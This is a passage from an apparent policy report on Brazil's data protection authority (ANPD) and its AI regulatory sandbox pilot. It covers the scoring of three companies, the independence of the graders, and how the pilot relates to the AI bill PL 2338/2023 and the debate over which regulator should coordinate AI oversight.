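The decision was nonetheless reasonable. A sandbox exists partly to find and correct faults, and a company that scores badly early has the most to correct. The ANPD's draft rules also kept the tests away from the market and the public, so keeping Synapse in the sandbox exposed few passengers to additional risk. The same reasoning would not have justified letting the company install a system with that score in busy stations. In practice, the 50-point mark triggered conditions and closer attention, and the ANPD would do better to describe it that way.

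Prevvine had described one of its data treatments as anonymisation, but the reviewers reclassified it as pseudonymisation. This finding had the clearest legal consequence, because it meant the LGPD still applied in full. The next cycle was to test whether the company's controls against re-identification worked.

This result depends less on the grader than the scores do, because the law sets the test. It also matters for Metatext, whose tests depended on the same distinction. If the banks' customer data were only pseudonymised, Metatext would also be handling personal data.

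The reviewers were independent of Prevvine but closely involved in the project. CIAAM/USP designed the method, helped the companies write their plans, advised them during the tests and then graded them. Its coordinator, Cristina Godoy Bernardo de Oliveira, also had academic ties to the people overseeing the work. Her co-authors on a paper presented at a conference in Ljubljana (Oliveira, Veiga et al., 2025) include Pita Costa and Lucas Costa dos Anjos, a member of the Sandbox Commission.

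Such ties are common in a small field, and the low scores suggest that the ties did not make the graders lenient. The greater worry is that nobody in the project had much reason to question the method. A team from another university could have regraded one company's file with little effort.

### The remaining cycles and the awards

All six cycles were over by 5 December 2026, according to Jornal GGN's *Quem testa a inteligência artificial antes que ela nos teste?* (2026). Oliveira is one of the article's three authors and so has an interest in presenting the pilot well. The article also reports that the method and seven monitoring reports, including the final one, are public. That number fits the ANPD's description of the pilot in the Global Privacy Assembly's *Entries submitted*, which mentions a report for each of the six cycles.

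The second cycle's results meeting with Metatext took place on 31 July, which left little more than four months for the other four cycles, or roughly a month each unless some overlapped. At that pace, the companies had little time to correct a fault, gather evidence of the correction and have the team test it again. A rise in a company's score over those months could reflect improved paperwork more than changes to the system. Rijo described the third cycle as still to come, relying on an undated ANPD report that recorded nothing after July, so that cycle may already have been under way or finished by October.

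The ANPD intended the final report to trace each system from its starting point to its last results, list the remaining risks and make recommendations to the regulator. The scores of 60 and 45 are from the middle of the year and may not match the companies' final results.

The pilot also won two awards in 2026, as Jornal GGN reports. The Brazilian institute for competition and innovation, IBCI, honoured it as an innovative public policy. The Global Privacy Assembly, an international forum of data protection authorities, gave it the People's Choice Award at a meeting in Brussels. The public votes on that award, under the rules of the Assembly's *Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2026*. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, separately gave the ANPD an award for responsible AI leadership, citing the sandbox and its work on generative AI. These awards show that privacy specialists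 regard the project well, but they are weak evidence that the tests made the three systems safer.

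## Sandboxes and the ANPD's role in Brazil's AI bill

PL 2338/2023 would give Brazil a general law on AI, with rights for people affected by AI systems, stricter duties for high-risk uses and fines for breaches. The ANPD planned and finished its pilot while Congress was still debating the bill.

### From the Senate to the Chamber

Pacheco (2023), then president of the Senate, explained when introducing *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023* that the text came from a commission of jurists set up in February 2022. The commission heard more than seventy experts and received 102 written contributions before it delivered a draft that December. Its members included Miriam Wimmer, the ANPD director who later wrote the board votes on the pilot.

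The Senate replaced the original bill with a substitute, a rewrite of the whole text. ITS Rio (2024) complained that the process had drawn little diversity of opinion and that nobody formally told contributors which proposals had been accepted or why. A deal between government and opposition got the substitute through committee on 5 December 2024, after the rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, removed some passages. Brasil de Fato reported that the dispute was about disinformation. The full Senate passed the bill on 10 December and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*).

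The Chamber has moved slowly. In April 2025 its president, Hugo Motta, created a special committee of 33 full members through an *Ato da Presidência* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2025). By 9 June 2026 the committee's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, had not finished the report, and Motta ruled out a vote that week. Motta also wanted to talk to the Senate first, according to *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026). Any change the deputies make sends the bill back to the Senate, so a text the senators dislike could delay it by months.

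In July, Congress postponed the vote until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). Ribeiro was still the rapporteur in August (PB Agora, *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital*, 2026). On 1 October, the Chamber was discussing the bill with 37 other proposals attached (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026). As of 5 December, the Chamber had apparently not voted and Ribeiro had apparently not published a competing text. The Senate's version is therefore the latest that either house has adopted.

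### Sandboxes in the 2023 text

Article 38 of Pacheco's original bill allowed a "competent authority" to authorise AI sandboxes for organisations that applied and met the requirements. Article 32 left the choice of authority to the executive.

Article 39 requires applicants to present a project that uses technology in a new way and brings some improvement, such as lower costs, greater safety or a benefit to consumers. They also need a discontinuity plan for when the authorisation ends. These conditions are looser than those of the ANPD's pilot, which required every project to promote algorithmic transparency. A bank with a faster fraud detector could meet article 39 even if its customers could not find out why the system had blocked their cards. The bill's discontinuity plan is meant to keep the project viable after the sandbox closes, whereas the pilot's deals mainly with people's rights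 and the remaining personal data.

Article 40 leaves most of the detail to later regulation. The authority would set the application procedure and could restrict or stop a sandbox, taking into account fundamental rights, consumers' rights and the security of personal data. The authority's rules would largely determine how well a sandbox protected the people in a test.

The bill's sandbox articles offer companies no relief from penalties, unlike the ANPD's call for applicants and the EU AI Act. Under the 2023 text, a company in a sandbox would still face the ordinary fines in article 36, which for a private company go up to 2 per cent of its group's Brazilian revenue, with a ceiling of R$50 million per infraction. The same article would also let the authority ban an offender from sandboxes for up to five years.

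The authority could still have shown some leniency. In setting a penalty, it has to consider good faith, cooperation and prompt correction, which a participant could demonstrate more easily than an outsider. Article 32 also lets the authority make agreements with companies to settle an irregularity or a legal uncertainty. The article refers to the LINDB, the statute in which the ANPD's lawyers found one of their two legal routes for the pilot. But the bill did not establish how far participants would be exposed to penalties, which a startup would want to know before deciding whether to apply.

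Under article 41 of the bill, sandbox participants remain liable for any damage their experiments cause to third parties. For high-risk systems, article 27 makes the supplier or operator liable without proof of fault, in proportion to its part in the damage. For other systems, fault is presumed and the supplier or operator must disprove it. If a medical chatbot on trial injured a patient by recommending a dangerous dose, the patient would not have to show that the developer had been careless. The developer could escape liability by proving, for instance, that the patient or someone else was solely to blame (article 28).

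The example is close to one of the pilot's cases. Article 17 lists health applications as high-risk, including those that assist diagnosis, so Prevvine's STAIDOC would probably fall under the stricter rules. Synapse's passenger-flow system is harder to place, because the article covers AI in critical infrastructure, such as traffic control, only when it is used as a safety device. The system might qualify if it prevents dangerous crowding, but might not if it only shortens queues. Metatext's security platform does not clearly match any item on the list.

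Companies whose AI systems were classified as high-risk would have duties that the pilot only partly covered. They would need automatic logs, reliability tests and technical means of explaining results (article 20). They would also need an algorithmic impact assessment by people with functional independence (articles 22 and 23). The pilot's ethical framework gave points for impact assessment and transparency, but a good score would not have shown that a company met these articles.

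### The national system of regulators

The Senate kept test environments in the bill, and CGI.br welcomed their availability to organisations of different sizes. The larger change for the ANPD was that the Senate's text sets up a national system for AI regulation and governance, known as the SIA, and makes the ANPD its coordinator.

The SIA is decentralised, with sector regulators handling AI in their own fields. According to a 2024 Senado Federal committee report, article 47 of the text then before the committee would make the competent authority the residual regulator, covering economic activities that have no regulator of their own. One amendment sought to delete the article. Deleting it might have left a recruitment tool, for example, with no obvious regulator under the new law, except where data protection or labour rules applied.

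The ANPD would thus regulate AI directly where no other agency does and coordinate the agencies elsewhere. How far it may direct those agencies is disputed. One proposal, meant to keep sector regulators' rules consistent, would let the ANPD set guidelines that those rules must follow. A legal opinion on the SIA by the research organisation Data Privacy Brasil (2025) examined whether this power conflicts with the ANPD's residual role of regulating where no other agency does.

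Sector regulators can run sandboxes too. Under article 34 of Pacheco's text, the competent authority must be informed of any sandbox involving AI that a sector regulator runs, and it may comment on whether the sandbox respects the purposes and principles of the law, but it cannot veto the sandbox. Suppose the insurance regulator let companies test pricing models, and the ANPD, as the competent authority, thought that one model penalised customers from poor districts. The ANPD could object, but the insurance regulator would decide whether the test continued.

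Binding guidelines would give the ANPD influence at an earlier stage. For example, it could require every AI sandbox to check for discrimination or publish an exit report, and the insurance regulator would have to include that requirement in its rules before admitting participants. If the guidelines were only advisory, the ANPD would have to persuade regulators to follow them. Either way, it could still use its existing powers under the LGPD against a sandbox participant that misused personal data.

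Coordination could also reduce the ANPD's role in running sandboxes. The pilot covered transport, medicine and a product for banks, and regulators in those fields could argue that they should run such tests. The ANPD's claim to host a sandbox would be strongest in fields without a regulator and in projects where data protection is the main issue.

The government has put forward its own bill on AI governance (Presidência da República, 2026). Under this bill, the ANPD would be the designated authority within the SIA, but the top body would be a new Brazilian council for AI, the CBIA. Its members would include the heads of up to five ministries and the head of the ANPD. The council would formulate, coordinate and supervise national AI policy, and the advisory bodies would include a committee on regulation and innovation.

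A likely reason for a separate bill is that, under Brazil's constitution, only the president can propose laws that create executive bodies, and PL 2338/2023 came from a senator. The government's version would make the ANPD's position more legally secure but place ministers above it on policy. That is awkward because the ANPD may have to investigate government systems, and the ministries using them could hold seats on the council.

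### Should the ANPD coordinate?

The ANPD argued for a leading role almost as soon as the bill appeared. *Análise preliminar pela Autoridade Nacional de Proteção de Dados (ANPD)*, by ANPD staff (Machado, Anjos and colleagues, 2023), calls the ANPD the "key authority" for regulating AI and data protection, mainly on the grounds that the bill and Brazil's data protection law overlap.

The LGPD and the bill both let people challenge automated decisions, but on different terms. Article 20 of the LGPD covers decisions that affect a person's interests, but only if they are made *solely* by automated processing. Article 9 of the bill does not have that restriction and also covers recommendations and predictions, but it requires a relevant legal effect or a significant impact on the person. A person refused a small discount by an algorithm might therefore have a claim only under the LGPD, while a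 person turned down by an official who followed an algorithm's advice might have one only under the bill. Machado and colleagues objected that the bill did not mention article 20 and would therefore cause legal uncertainty.

They argued that two regulators might write rules on the same right and punish a company twice for the same conduct, and that the company could then challenge the penalties in court. They also cited a joint recommendation by the European Data Protection Supervisor and the European Data Protection Board that data protection authorities supervise AI.

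The ANPD's request on sandboxes was more modest than its claim to overall leadership. Machado and colleagues supported the bill's provisions but wanted more specific rules for tests that use personal data. They pointed to the draft EU AI Act, which would involve the data protection authority in every such sandbox, even if it was not the AI regulator. The draft also limited the reuse of personal data in sandboxes to certain public-interest purposes and required companies to process the data in an isolated environment. The ANPD's sandbox proposal would work even if Congress chose another coordinator, and it seems easier to defend than the leadership claim.

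The ANPD had its own interest in who should get the new powers. In its comments on the Senate's substitute, it made the same case again, describing itself as created to protect a right that spans the public and private spheres (ANPD, 2024).

The main argument against the ANPD as coordinator is that its expertise is in personal data, which many AI systems don't use. For example, a model that predicts turbine failures could cause a blackout without using personal data, and the electricity regulator would understand that risk far better than the ANPD. Defenders of the sector agencies also fear that a permanent coordinator would intrude on the agencies' decisions. One alternative raised in the Chamber's debate is a rotating coordinator, elected by the SIA's members for a two-year term.

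A rotating coordinator would find it harder to gain authority over the other regulators, but it would also have little time to build up staff and methods. A company in a long test might have to deal with two coordinators. The objection about expertise is stronger against a single AI regulator than against a coordinator, because under the Senate's text the electricity regulator would still handle the turbine. CGI.br supported both the decentralised design and the choice of the ANPD to coordinate it.

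Capacity is a harder problem. The backlog of sanction cases that Queiroz criticised suggests that the ANPD was struggling with the duties it already had. It also depended on a university to design and run the pilot's tests, even though only three companies took part. The usual reply is that the regulator is growing, helped by its change into an agency, but to coordinate a whole system of regulators it would need its own staff who can judge such tests.

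### The ANPD's own rules and the pilot's link to the bill

The pilot is formally connected to the ANPD's own rulemaking on AI, item 19 on the agency's regulatory agenda for 2023 and 2024. It was meant to inform the impact analysis, in which an agency compares its options before writing a rule. In late 2024 the ANPD asked the public for input on automated decisions under article 20, and it then carried AI over to its agenda for 2025 and 2026. The ANPD does not appear to have issued a final regulation by early December 2026.

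Such a regulation could explain what counts as clear and adequate information about an automated decision, a subject the pilot collected evidence on. It could not replace the bill, because the ANPD can regulate only what the LGPD covers and so could not set duties for AI that uses no personal data. The ANPD would also struggle to create a general right to human review like the one in article 10 of the bill, because article 20 of the LGPD does not require a human reviewer.

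The documented links between the pilot and the bill are mostly in the ANPD's arguments and staff. When Machado and colleagues asked for the ANPD to have a role in AI sandboxes, they cited the work it had begun with CAF that May towards the pilot. Lucas Costa dos Anjos, a co-author, later sat on the Sandbox Commission, and Wimmer worked on both the jurists' draft and the pilot.

The pilot was based on existing law, including the 2021 startup law, and tested systems against the LGPD and an ethical framework. It may also have served as a rehearsal for the bill, since an agency that hopes to oversee AI sandboxes benefits from having run one. There is less reason to think its results influenced Congress.

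The dates suggest that the pilot's findings have not influenced the bill. The Senate voted on the bill six months before the ANPD invited applications for the pilot. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) reports that the Chamber's special committee held 12 hearings between 20 May and 30 September 2025. The ANPD named the selected companies two weeks after the last hearing, so speakers could have mentioned the pilot's design but had no test results to cite. The ANPD published its first monitoring report in July 2026, after the Chamber had postponed its vote. No report on the bill appears to have cited the pilot's findings since then, though Ribeiro could still use them if the committee's report remains unfinished.
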